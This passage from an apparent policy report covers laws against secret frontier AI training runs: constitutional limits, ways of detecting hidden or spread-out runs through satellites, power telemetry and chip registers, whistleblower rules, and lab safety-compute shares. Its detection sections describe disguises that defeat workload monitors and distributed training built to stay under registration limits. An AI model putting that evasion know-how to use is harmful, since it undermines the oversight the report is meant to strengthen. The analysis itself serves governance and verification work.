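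Some researchers might move abroad to escape the risk of prison, though there is little direct evidence on whether they would. They would have much more reason to leave if the law made their work illegal than if it only required their employer to file a notice. Congress could extend the offence to Americans working overseas, as Hawley's bill does, but that would not cover foreign researchers who went home.

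Graded penalties would meet some of these objections. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a data-centre reporting bill with fines of up to $50,000 a day for negligent failures to report and up to $100,000 for knowing ones. A law on training runs could add prison as a third level, for people who deliberately hide a run or lie about it.

### Constitutional objections

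An American company could not invoke the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination to avoid giving notice, because only individuals have that right. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an employee must hand over company records even if they would incriminate that employee.

An individual developer, or an officer who had to sign a personal statement, would have a better self-incrimination argument than a company. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Court ruled that the government could not punish a gambler for failing to register when gambling was illegal almost everywhere, since registering meant confessing. But in *California v. Byers* (1971), it upheld a law that made drivers stop and give their names after an accident, because driving is lawful and most accidents involve no crime. A duty to give notice of a lawful training run resembles the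 driver's duty, but if the government had already banned the run, the duty looks more like the gambler's. Congress could address the self-incrimination problem by barring prosecutors from using a notice as evidence against the person who signed it. No court has decided how these cases apply to AI training, since no US law yet requires notice of a run.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to force people to speak. Courts are more likely to uphold a law that requires plain facts, such as a start date, a location or an amount of compute, than one that makes a company express a view on a disputed subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A form that required a developer to rate the danger its model posed to humanity could meet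 the same objection.

Keeping the notice confidential would help the government's case, but might not be enough to win it. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the attorney general the names of their major donors, even though the state was supposed to keep them private. A narrow notice would probably survive, because that case concerned freedom of association and a data centre's address is much less sensitive than a list of donors. The Supreme Court has not decided whether training a model is a form of speech. If it is, developers could challenge a permit system as advance censorship.

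Trade secrets are a form of property, so a company might claim compensation if the government revealed them. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned test data that a pesticide maker had given to a federal agency. The Supreme Court held that publishing the data could require compensation if the law had guaranteed secrecy when the company submitted it, but not if the company had known then that the agency could disclose it. The government would therefore be less likely to owe compensation under an AI law that specified from the start which facts would become public than under one that promised secrecy and later withdrew the promise. Federal employees who leak trade secrets can already go to prison for up to a year. No court has yet decided whether the size or location of a training run qualifies as a trade secret under a law of this kind.

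## Could a secret training run be found?

A ban on secret training depends on the government's ability to find hidden runs. Officials might have to find an unknown data centre, find an undeclared run in a known one, or check that a declared run is what the developer says it is. An established company would most likely hide a run in a known data centre, because its chips are already there, a secret site would cost billions of dollars, and one training run looks much like another from outside the building.

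A larger training run leaves more to detect. The imagined company's run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would keep about 72,000 H100 chips busy for four months if they ran at 40 per cent of full speed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW), so this run would draw about 94 MW, roughly as much as 75,000 American homes.

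### Finding an unknown site

Sales records are a good place to start, because few companies can make advanced AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million have Chinese owners, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think closer tracing would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for, more than ten times as many as the imagined company's run needs.

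A government could do better than Epoch by requiring sellers and owners to register their chips. This looks practical for new chips because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors. Chips already sold are harder to cover because their owners would have to come forward. A register would show who owns a chip, and perhaps where it is, but not what it is being used for.

Satellite images can show where the chips are. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 MW of heat and needs cooling towers or very large chillers to remove it. These stand out next to a building of that size, because only 3 per cent of small and medium-sized American commercial buildings have a cooling tower. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. At 1,000 H100s the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's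 or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

The imagined company's site is far above that limit. Epoch AI already maps large AI data centres from satellite images, permits and knowledge of how companies build them. By November 2025 its map covered about 15 per cent of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The other 85 per cent isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch looked for the largest sites first.

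Electricity records are more useful for checking a suspected site than for finding one. A data centre uses a lot of power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that a US government agency has identified. Officials would need other evidence to narrow the list. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) suggest using the records of companies that supply other specialised data-centre equipment, then inspecting suspect sites. They also propose that inspectors compare buildings with their plans to check for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants.

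Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a secret facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owner actively hides it, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The imagined company's run falls within that range. Their 10,000-chip limit for satellite detection is based on a single piece of public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to see more.

### An undeclared run at a known site

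Officials can know that a data centre exists without knowing much about the work inside it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a directory entry updated in September 2026, estimates that the Nebraska site has the computing power of 199,000 H100s and a capacity of 237 MW, but lists its user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". The imagined company's run would take about six weeks there, and the site would look the same from above before and after. Google's data centres are well known, but in January 2026 LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could name only two companies, OpenAI and xAI, publicly known to have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP.

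If a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider's bills show how many it used and for how long, which sets an upper limit on training compute. They don't show whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions. A developer that owns its data centre has no outside provider whose bills could be checked.

Researchers have therefore tried to recognise training from its physical effects. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as answering a question. This affects the readings, so a program can learn to recognise training from labelled examples.

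Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached a probe to a chip's power supply and sampled the current ten million times a second. They found it especially easy to recognise when the computer was updating the model's parameters. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, propose using a single power meter for the whole building. About once a second in a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular pattern that software can detect.

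All these methods look for signs of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that instead records a chip's current during the work the operator has declared, and raises an alarm at any other pattern.

| Method | Tested on | Result without disguise | Result against the hardest disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip's own readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | Nine types of chip, 1,404 runs | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy |
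| Probe on the chip's power supply (Gargiulo and Kulp) | One H200 chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with a second test |
| Meter for the whole building (Kimpson, Baker and Graham) | Simulated data | At least 96% of five-minute periods detected | 27% of five-minute periods, but 87% of runs within a day |
| Comparison with declared work (Kimpson) | One H200 chip | At least 99.9% of five-second periods detected | At least 99.9% |

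The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried also slowed the work by 28 to 69 per cent. In a small training experiment, the disguise that worked best against the building meter needed 93 per cent more compute to produce an equally good model. If that held at full scale, the imagined company's four-month run would take nearly eight months.

The chip's own readings are the easiest to collect but also the easiest for the owner to falsify. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) notes that current chips provide little trustworthy data and that a well-funded owner can modify them. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their method needs tamper-proof hardware to work against such an owner. Their method suits a cloud provider better, since a customer who rents a chip usually can't alter its readings. An inspector can put a probe or meter outside the owner's control,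 but nobody has yet tried the building meter at a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could cause a false alarm.

False alarms are a bigger problem at scale. Kimpson's monitor gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. At that rate, 72,000 chips would produce about 8,000 an hour, so inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many at once. The monitor also fails if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording the declared work, because it then treats training as normal and raises no alarm. Inspectors can test the monitor by running some training of their own, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every fault of this kind.

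All four methods also fail to measure how much compute went into one model, which is what a notification duty depends on. A frontier developer trains models all the time, mostly in small experiments that need no notice. If a meter showed four months of steady training in a building that was supposed to be serving customers, the company would have to explain itself. But if the company had declared that it used the building for experiments, the same reading would look normal, and somebody would still have to read the training logs to find out whether the compute went into one large model.

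### Checking a declared run

Once a developer has declared a run, an auditor can start by checking whether the declared computation fits the number of chips and how long they ran. Suppose the imagined company declares 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the American threshold, but its records show 72,000 H100s assigned to the run for four months. The chips would have been working at only 12 per cent of full speed, when 40 per cent is normal. The auditor would then know to ask why, and the company might have a good explanation, such as long breakdowns.

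An auditor also needs to know that the logs are genuine. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), from Oxford, proposes putting a device on every cable that carries information in or out of a data centre. Each device calculates a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor can later ask for the data behind a hash and have a secure facility check it, so the developer can't substitute a harmless-looking version. Koopmanschap and Barten list a complementary method, in which the verifier reruns parts of the declared work to see whether they give the declared result.

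These checks are much easier than finding an unknown site because the developer has to cooperate. They can still miss work that the developer did not declare, unless the devices cover every cable and someone has counted every chip.

### Training across many small sites

A developer could try to avoid detection by spreading its chips over many sites, each too small for anyone to notice. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (May 2026), Rahman asked whether frontier-scale training could work that way. Rahman assumes that the developer has up to two years, that the sites communicate over ordinary internet connections, and that each site stays within the computing power of 16 H100s, the strictest registration limit anyone has proposed.

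Rahman built a simulator that starts with the operations the chips perform and makes two deductions:

useful compute = operations performed × efficiency × size adjustment

Efficiency falls because when sites are slow to exchange results, their versions of the model diverge, and some of the training is lost when they are combined. The size adjustment is needed because a small site can hold only a small model, so a developer with a huge amount of compute spread across such sites has to train a small model for far longer than is worthwhile.

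| Target | Sites | Hardware cost | Efficiency | Useful compute after both deductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 80% | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 37% | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 39% | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman sets each target after the deduction for efficiency but before the size adjustment. To reach 10^26, the chips perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations, and only 8 per cent of those count as useful after both adjustments. Reaching 10^25 costs about three times as much as it would at a single site. Existing laws count the operations performed, so a developer would cross a legal threshold of 10^26 with less hardware than the table shows, though its model would be weaker.

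The simulator's estimates are least reliable for the largest runs. The largest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/200 of 10^26. Rahman took the main efficiency figures from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. The simulator also assumes that the developer has enough training data and that no site falls behind. Rahman is more confident that such training can cross the legal thresholds than about the exact cost.

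For now, a developer has little reason to pay these costs. The EU AI Act and the three state laws don't require anyone to register a cluster of chips, so a run in one large building is as legal as one spread across 4,706 small ones. A strict permit system or a pause would give developers a reason to hide a run this way.

Rahman also rated six countermeasures. The simulator can estimate how the memory limit and the bandwidth caps affect cost, but the other ratings are a matter of judgement.

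| Countermeasure | Against companies and other private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping internet speeds | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Limit on chip memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
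| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

The location checks would time how long a chip takes to answer a coded message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. Current chips don't have this feature, and many can't get it through an update. Inspections have a precedent in arms control, where the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear sites at short notice. Finding even one small site could lead inspectors to the others.

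The memory limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman works. Its Technical Governance Team had proposed an international agreement that would require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s in one cluster to register. But some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay under the computing limit and still hold quite a large model. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore adds a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

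MIRI says this nearly doubles the cost of a secret run and requires five times as many sites. Rahman's paper, published a month later, also gives five times as many sites but puts the extra cost at about 50 per cent for a 10^25 model. On either figure, such a run would cost tens of millions of dollars, which a large developer could easily afford. The extra sites matter more than the extra cost, because 170 sites need many more technicians, landlords and suppliers than 34 do, and any of those people might reveal the run.

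### Employees who speak up

Employees can tell officials what a company was doing, which officials would otherwise have to infer from meter readings and satellite images. Engineers know which model a run belongs to, and finance staff know who approved it. After the incident on the German wiki, OpenAI employees made it public by talking to Reuters. Whether others do the same depends partly on how the company can retaliate against them.

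California's SB 53 protects any employee of a frontier developer who reports what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the law, including SB 53 itself, to a government agency or a senior colleague. It also protects "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. LawAI thinks this group probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety, but a court may have to decide. Contractors are in neither group, although companies often hire them to test models for dangerous abilities.

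A large developer must also give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, send them monthly updates, and report to its directors every quarter. If it punishes an employee for speaking up, the state can fine it up to $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for most other breaches of SB 53. The employee can also sue. If they show that their report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove it would have acted the same way without the report. LawAI says a successful employee could get damages. But Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for not providing for compensatory or punitive damages, and expects long disputes over what employees can claim.

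These rules would do little today for someone who reported only a large undeclared run, because SB 53 doesn't require the company to declare it. An engineer would have to link the run to some other breach, such as a false public statement, or be a covered employee who thought the run was dangerous. If a law required notice, failing to give it would be a breach that any employee in California could report under the state's general whistleblower law. A notification duty would help officials find hidden runs even without a meter.

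Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have protected more whistleblowers. One covered contractors as well as employees, according to a California Legislature analysis. In December 2025 the San Francisco Public Press reported that amendments made between 2 and 5 September had removed contractors, board members and most staff from the definition of a whistleblower, and narrowed the dangers whistleblowers could report. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the paper he couldn't recall the details. By contrast, federal laws on aviation, cars and railways protect contractors too, and let them report any safety hazard.

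Under SB 53, a covered employee who reports a danger needs only reasonable cause to believe it exists, but the danger must be large enough to count as a catastrophic risk. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, told the paper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk might cause. That overstates the test, because the employee doesn't need proof, but LawAI also fears that the high bar for catastrophic risk will discourage people from speaking up.

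Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version as a way to protect the public without exposing companies' trade secrets to unfair use. But a confidential report that a run exists, like a confidential notice, need not reveal trade secrets. The blog post *More on SB 53* argues that the whistleblower provisions have serious side effects in a state that already had general whistleblower protection.

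New York relies on its existing whistleblower law, which LawAI considers broader than California's because it covers contractors and reports of danger to the public even when nobody has broken a law. *Certified Safe* recommended stronger federal protection before any approval system begins. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report breaches of federal law in AI development, or a company's failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger.

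A reward gives whistleblowers a reason to come forward, whereas protection only keeps them from losing out. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate had passed by May 2026, would similarly reward people who report illegal chip exports. Rahman suggests extending such rewards to people who report unauthorised training runs.

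But a share of a small fine is a small reward. A company that failed to register in New York for a year would owe $365,000, so an informant would get between $36,500 and $109,500. The FRONTIER Act's fine of $10,000 a day would make the reward ten times as large. Many AI researchers hold shares worth far more than either reward. William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing in 2024 that departing staff risked losing all their shares unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI had dropped that policy a few months before the hearing. SB 53 does not mention the loss of shares, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

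### When detection gets harder

A ban with a lower threshold covers smaller training runs, which leave less to see. The table shows what a four-month run would need with hardware working at 40 per cent of full speed, and what Koopmanschap and Barten found about cooling equipment.

| Size of run | H100s needed | Power | Cooling equipment in satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | About 24,000 | 31 MW | Distinctive for the size of the building |
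| 10^25 FLOP | About 2,400 | 3 MW | Similar to a hospital's or supermarket's |
| 10^24 FLOP | About 240 | 0.3 MW | Hardly distinctive |

Satellites could therefore help enforce the American threshold at hidden sites, but would help little with the European one. Even a run of 10^26 FLOP would need only about 4,000 H100s and 5 MW if the developer was willing to take two years. A lower threshold matters less at known sites, because inspectors can monitor the chips there however small the run is, though they would have many more sites to visit.

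Better hardware has a similar effect. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, a run that draws 31 MW today would draw about 3 MW in five years, too little for satellites to pick out. At large known sites, runs are hard to catch because they can be short. The biggest sites could already pass 10^26 FLOP in about a day, so an inspector who came every three months would almost certainly miss the run. A permanent meter would have a better chance: in simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the building meter caught 44 per cent of the best-disguised runs within an hour and 87 per cent within a day.

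A training run is far easier to hide with a government's help. A state can keep foreign aircraft away, falsify electricity records and refuse inspections. It may not even need the public grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred megawatts. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes high in general but low against states, because one country's law can't protect an insider in another. Other governments would have to rely on spies, satellites and the sales records of foreign chip makers.

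A government that wanted to hide a project from its own legislature could classify the work and prosecute staff who revealed it. Staff in California also couldn't count on the extra protection SB 53 gives whistleblowers, because the law doesn't treat lawful federal activity as a catastrophic risk.

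## How much should go to safety, and how much does?

A law that sets a minimum safety share must specify both the percentage and what it applies to. That could be all of a company's compute, only the compute it uses for research, or a research budget that includes salaries. This choice can matter more than the percentage, since 25 per cent of all compute may be much more than a third of research compute.

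### Proposals since 2023

The best-known figure is one third. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which the journal Science published in May 2024, Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues (2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least that share of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets on safety and ethical use. They did not ask legislators to make the share compulsory. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao have all won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

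The only reason they gave for the number is that a third would be comparable to what companies spend on capabilities. That is only loosely true, because if the other two thirds all went to capabilities, safety would get half as much as capabilities. They did not calculate how much research the problems require, and probably could not have, since they also wrote that they did not know whether technical work could solve some of the problems in time. The third would also pay for more than research on making models safe. They included tools to detect influence campaigns, biological threats and cyberattacks that use AI, and "ethical use" could cover many other things.

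Hinton later applied the same fraction to compute, telling CBS News in April 2025 that AI companies should devote about a third of their computing power to safety research. CBS News asked the leading companies how much they were devoting, and none gave a number. A third of all compute is a much bigger demand than a third of a research budget. A company that used 70 per cent of its chips to answer customers' questions could not meet it even if it used all the rest for safety research.

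The most detailed proposal is AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published on 5 August 2026 after most of a week's work. One of its options is for the US government to require frontier developers to use, for example, at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 per cent for capability research. Developers would have to publish the results of the safety research and most of its code. They could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to AI safety charities.

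This 25 per cent is stricter than it looks, because five sixths of the 30 per cent of compute that does not serve customers would have to go to safety. The group wants to slow the development of more powerful models as well as fund safety research, and the customer minimum lets companies keep earning money while they do less research. A high enough safety minimum would slow development on its own.

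AI Futures Project offers 70 and 25 per cent as examples and does not explain why it chose them over, say, 60 and 35. It proposes starting with a safety minimum of about 5 per cent, because that is low enough to do little harm even if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities. The government would raise the minimum to something like 25 per cent once the rules seemed to be producing safety progress without too much capability progress. The group suggests 5 to 20 per cent for a pilot. Its projections assume that spending 25 per cent of compute on safety would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 per cent on them directly.

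State Senator Josh Becker, a California Democrat, wants state law to require major developers to dedicate a minimum percentage of their research to safety. His Frontier AI Safety Act would also require them to report the investment publicly and undergo independent verification, according to *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*, a late October 2026 report by the radio station KALW. KALW does not give the percentage or explain whether "research" means money, compute or staff.

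Becker told KALW he wanted a law because people do not always know why an AI system does what it does, but he gave no reason for any particular number. He may not have chosen a number yet, since he was hosting a forum that week on what safety research is under way and where the gaps are. KALW reported in its headline that Becker was preparing to introduce the bill, but wrote in the article as if he already had. The headline is more likely to be right, because California's legislature finished its regular business for the year in August and a new session does not begin until 7 December.

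If Becker's percentage applies only to research, a developer could double its customer business without having to devote any more to safety. Under AI Futures Project's plan, the safety requirement would grow with the rest of the company's compute.

Two other recent initiatives do not seem to address safety spending. On 18 November Governor Newsom released recommendations for stronger AI laws, including state safety standards, emergency shutdowns and a power to limit the use of AI to build its own successors. The summary in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) does not mention any share for safety. In September, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on monitoring their models and having auditors check their controls. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the accord does not commit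 them to any amount of compute for safety research.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent

On 5 July 2023, before any of these proposals appeared, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, to be led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team was to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to this problem over the four years.

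The words "to date" fixed the promised amount in 2023, while the company kept growing. In January 2026 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, put its computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2 per cent of the 2025 capacity. The promised amount would be larger if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Even so, OpenAI could have kept its promise in full while the share of its compute spent on the problem fell to a few per cent. The announcement also left unclear whether the team would have the whole fifth throughout the four years or would have to spread a fixed total over them.

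The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Days later, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, Fortune reported that its compute had never come close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads AI Futures Project, told Fortune that, by his count, the staff working on the long-term safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16.

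Five US senators asked OpenAI in July 2024 whether it would honour the pledge. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that the company had committed at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety over several years, and that the commitment had always covered safety work across the whole company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, repeated the pledge on 1 August.

This promise differs from the one OpenAI announced in 2023. It appears to cover compute that the company acquired later, which makes it bigger. But it also counts every kind of safety work, whereas the original was only for controlling superintelligent systems, so even routine product work, such as training ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests, might count. Fortune's sources described one team's compute, so their account is strong evidence that OpenAI had not been keeping the original promise, but it does not settle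 whether OpenAI kept the broader one. To settle that, OpenAI would have to publish how much compute it used for safety and what it counted.

### One week at Anthropic

The most direct figure for any developer covers a single week. On 17 September 2026 the company published Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an estimate of how it divides its compute. From 13 to 20 July, about 6 per cent of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

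Anthropic calls its estimates conservative. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) also reports the company's warning that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment, because some safety research depends more on people than on chips. A researcher who spends three months reading transcripts to work out why a model lied may use almost no compute, far less than a team testing training recipes. Safety's share of Anthropic's staff or budget could therefore be well above 6 per cent.

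The estimate could also be wrong in either direction. Gan notes that it relies on best-effort labels, so someone had to decide whether each piece of work was for safety. It also covers only one week. If a large training run finished on 12 July, capability research would have used less compute than usual that week, and safety's share would look high even though the safety teams had changed nothing. Anthropic produced the figure itself, but it plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor measurements like this one.

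Anthropic also published a figure of about 12 per cent, which reporters interpret differently. Mint and Business Today take it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) takes it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute, which would not measure safety work. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives a range of 6 to 12 per cent for "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. The 6 per cent figure is safer to use.

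### What the stock-market filing adds

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to accounts it published on 26 October, before selling shares to the public (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) compares this with the $2.38 billion cost of serving paying customers, which equals 27 per cent of the total, and concludes that at least 73 per cent of the company's compute spending went on something else. The equivalent figure for 2025 was at least 62 per cent.

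The 73 per cent includes safety work, but also training new models, running experiments, staff use of Claude and free access for the public. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 per cent of the total, for training, research and internal use. Its table of the accounts has no line for safety. According to Gan, Anthropic plans and assesses its compute as a whole instead of by individual workload. A law with a minimum safety share would make the company keep separate accounts for safety, which it doesn't appear to do now.

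The filing and the July estimate together allow a rough calculation. If 6 per cent of the $5.93 billion went to safety, that was about $360 million in six months, or 4 per cent of all Anthropic's compute spending. The two figures don't match perfectly, since the sample week fell just after the half-year ended and some internal use isn't research. But the result is close enough to show how much the proposals would ask of a company of this size:

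| Safety share | Cost over six months | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimated present level: 6% of research compute | $0.36 billion | 4% |
| AI Futures Project's starting point: 5% of all compute | $0.45 billion | 5% |
| OpenAI's 2024 wording: 20% of all compute | $1.79 billion | 20% |
| One third of research compute | $1.98 billion | 22% |
| AI Futures Project's later example: 25% of all compute | $2.24 billion | 25% |
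| One third of all compute | $2.98 billion | 33% |

The appeal by Bengio and colleagues would be closest to the fourth row, but it concerned budgets, which also cover staff. Becker's bill cannot be placed in the table without a percentage.

On these figures, Anthropic falls just short of the 5 per cent starting point, although the calculation is too rough for such a small gap to mean much. To reach a third of research compute, it would have to spend five and a half times as much on safety. It could do this without buying more chips by moving compute out of capability research, which would then have about 29 per cent less. Buying more compute for safety and leaving capability research unchanged would cost about $2.4 billion extra. That is more than the $1.6 billion difference in the table because the new compute also adds to the research total, of which safety must be a third. Anthropic made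 an operating loss of $693 million in the same six months, on revenue of $16.3 billion.

AI Futures Project's customer minimum would be a bigger change than any safety share in the table. Paying and free users together account for at most 34 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending, about half the 70 per cent in the example.

Compute spending also leaves out what a company gives up for safety. Gan cites the filing's statement that Anthropic has delayed some releases and limited early access to some models so that its safety measures could keep pace. A month's delay to a leading model could cost more in lost sales than the safety teams spend on chips, but it would not count towards a minimum share. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi argues that Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company in the filing, and so played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

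### The other developers

Much less is known about the other developers. Gan cites Epoch AI estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, and about 60 per cent of Anthropic's in 2025. None of these figures separates safety research from capability research, so we can't tell from them whether safety's share of OpenAI's research rose or fell. For an economic model in November 2026, Gan assumed that safety gets 5 per cent of all compute. The only company figure Gan listed beside that assumption was Anthropic's 6 per cent of research compute.

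*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blog post from January, uses three developers' publications to estimate safety's share of their research output. Its author found that Anthropic's share had been falling and concluded that the company's reputation for safety rests mostly on its work from around 2023. The author admits that the method counts every publication equally, so a short post counts for as much as a year-long study.

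A reader raised a more basic objection in the comments on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* Frontier developers rarely publish research that would help a rival build a stronger model, so most of the work that safety should be compared with is missing. A company that published all its safety papers and none of its capability papers would score 100 per cent, however little it spent on safety. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of other science, which lowers its score by making safety look like a smaller part of its work.

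| Quantity | Figure | How it is known |
|---|---|---|
| Safety's share of Anthropic's research compute, 13–20 July 2026 | About 6% | Measured by Anthropic, using best-effort labels |
| Safety's share of all Anthropic's compute spending | About 4% | Rough calculation from the July figure and the filing |
| Anthropic's compute spending outside paying customers, first half of 2026 | At least 73% | Calculated from the company's accounts; not a safety figure |
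| Research and development's share of OpenAI's compute spending, 2025 | About half | Estimated by Epoch AI; not a safety figure |
| Safety's share of compute at OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI | Unknown | No figure comparable to Anthropic's |
| Safety's share of staff or total budget at these five companies | Unknown | Publication counts are a poor substitute |

A legislature that chose a percentage now would not know whether it exceeded what companies already do. A minimum of 5 per cent of research compute would have required nothing new of Anthropic in that week of July, but it might require much more from a company that has never published a figure. Becker's bill would make developers report their safety investment as well as meet a minimum. If reporting began a year before the minimum took effect, California could see how much each company was investing before setting the minimum.

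## How could safety spending be defined and checked?

A law that sets a minimum safety share has to define which spending counts as safety and choose the total that the percentage applies to.

Consider an invented developer that spends $12 billion a year on compute for research, $8 billion on compute for customers and $3 billion on pay for research staff. Of the research compute, $2.4 billion goes to work that somebody might call safety:

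| Work | Yearly cost | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research and research on dangerous abilities | $0.6 billion | Counts | Counts |
| Security research | $0.3 billion | Does not count | Counts |
| Content filters | $0.5 billion | Does not count | Counts |
| Training models to follow instructions | $1.0 billion | Does not count | Counts |
| Total that counts | | $0.6 billion | $2.4 billion |

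Alignment research is the study of how to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend. Security research covers ways to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, and content filters are programs that block dangerous requests and answers.

The developer's safety share can be anything from 3 to 20 per cent, depending on the definitions:

| Base | Size | Narrow share | Broad share |
|---|---|---|---|
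| Research compute | $12 billion | 5% | 20% |
| Research budget (compute and pay) | $15 billion | 4% | 16% |
| All compute | $20 billion | 3% | 12% |

If the law required 20 per cent of research compute, the developer would fail on the narrow definition and just pass on the broad one. If it required a third of the research budget, the developer would need $5 billion and would fail on both. (These sums leave out the pay of safety staff. Counting it would not get the developer to a third of its research budget unless $2.6 billion of the $3 billion went to people working on safety.)

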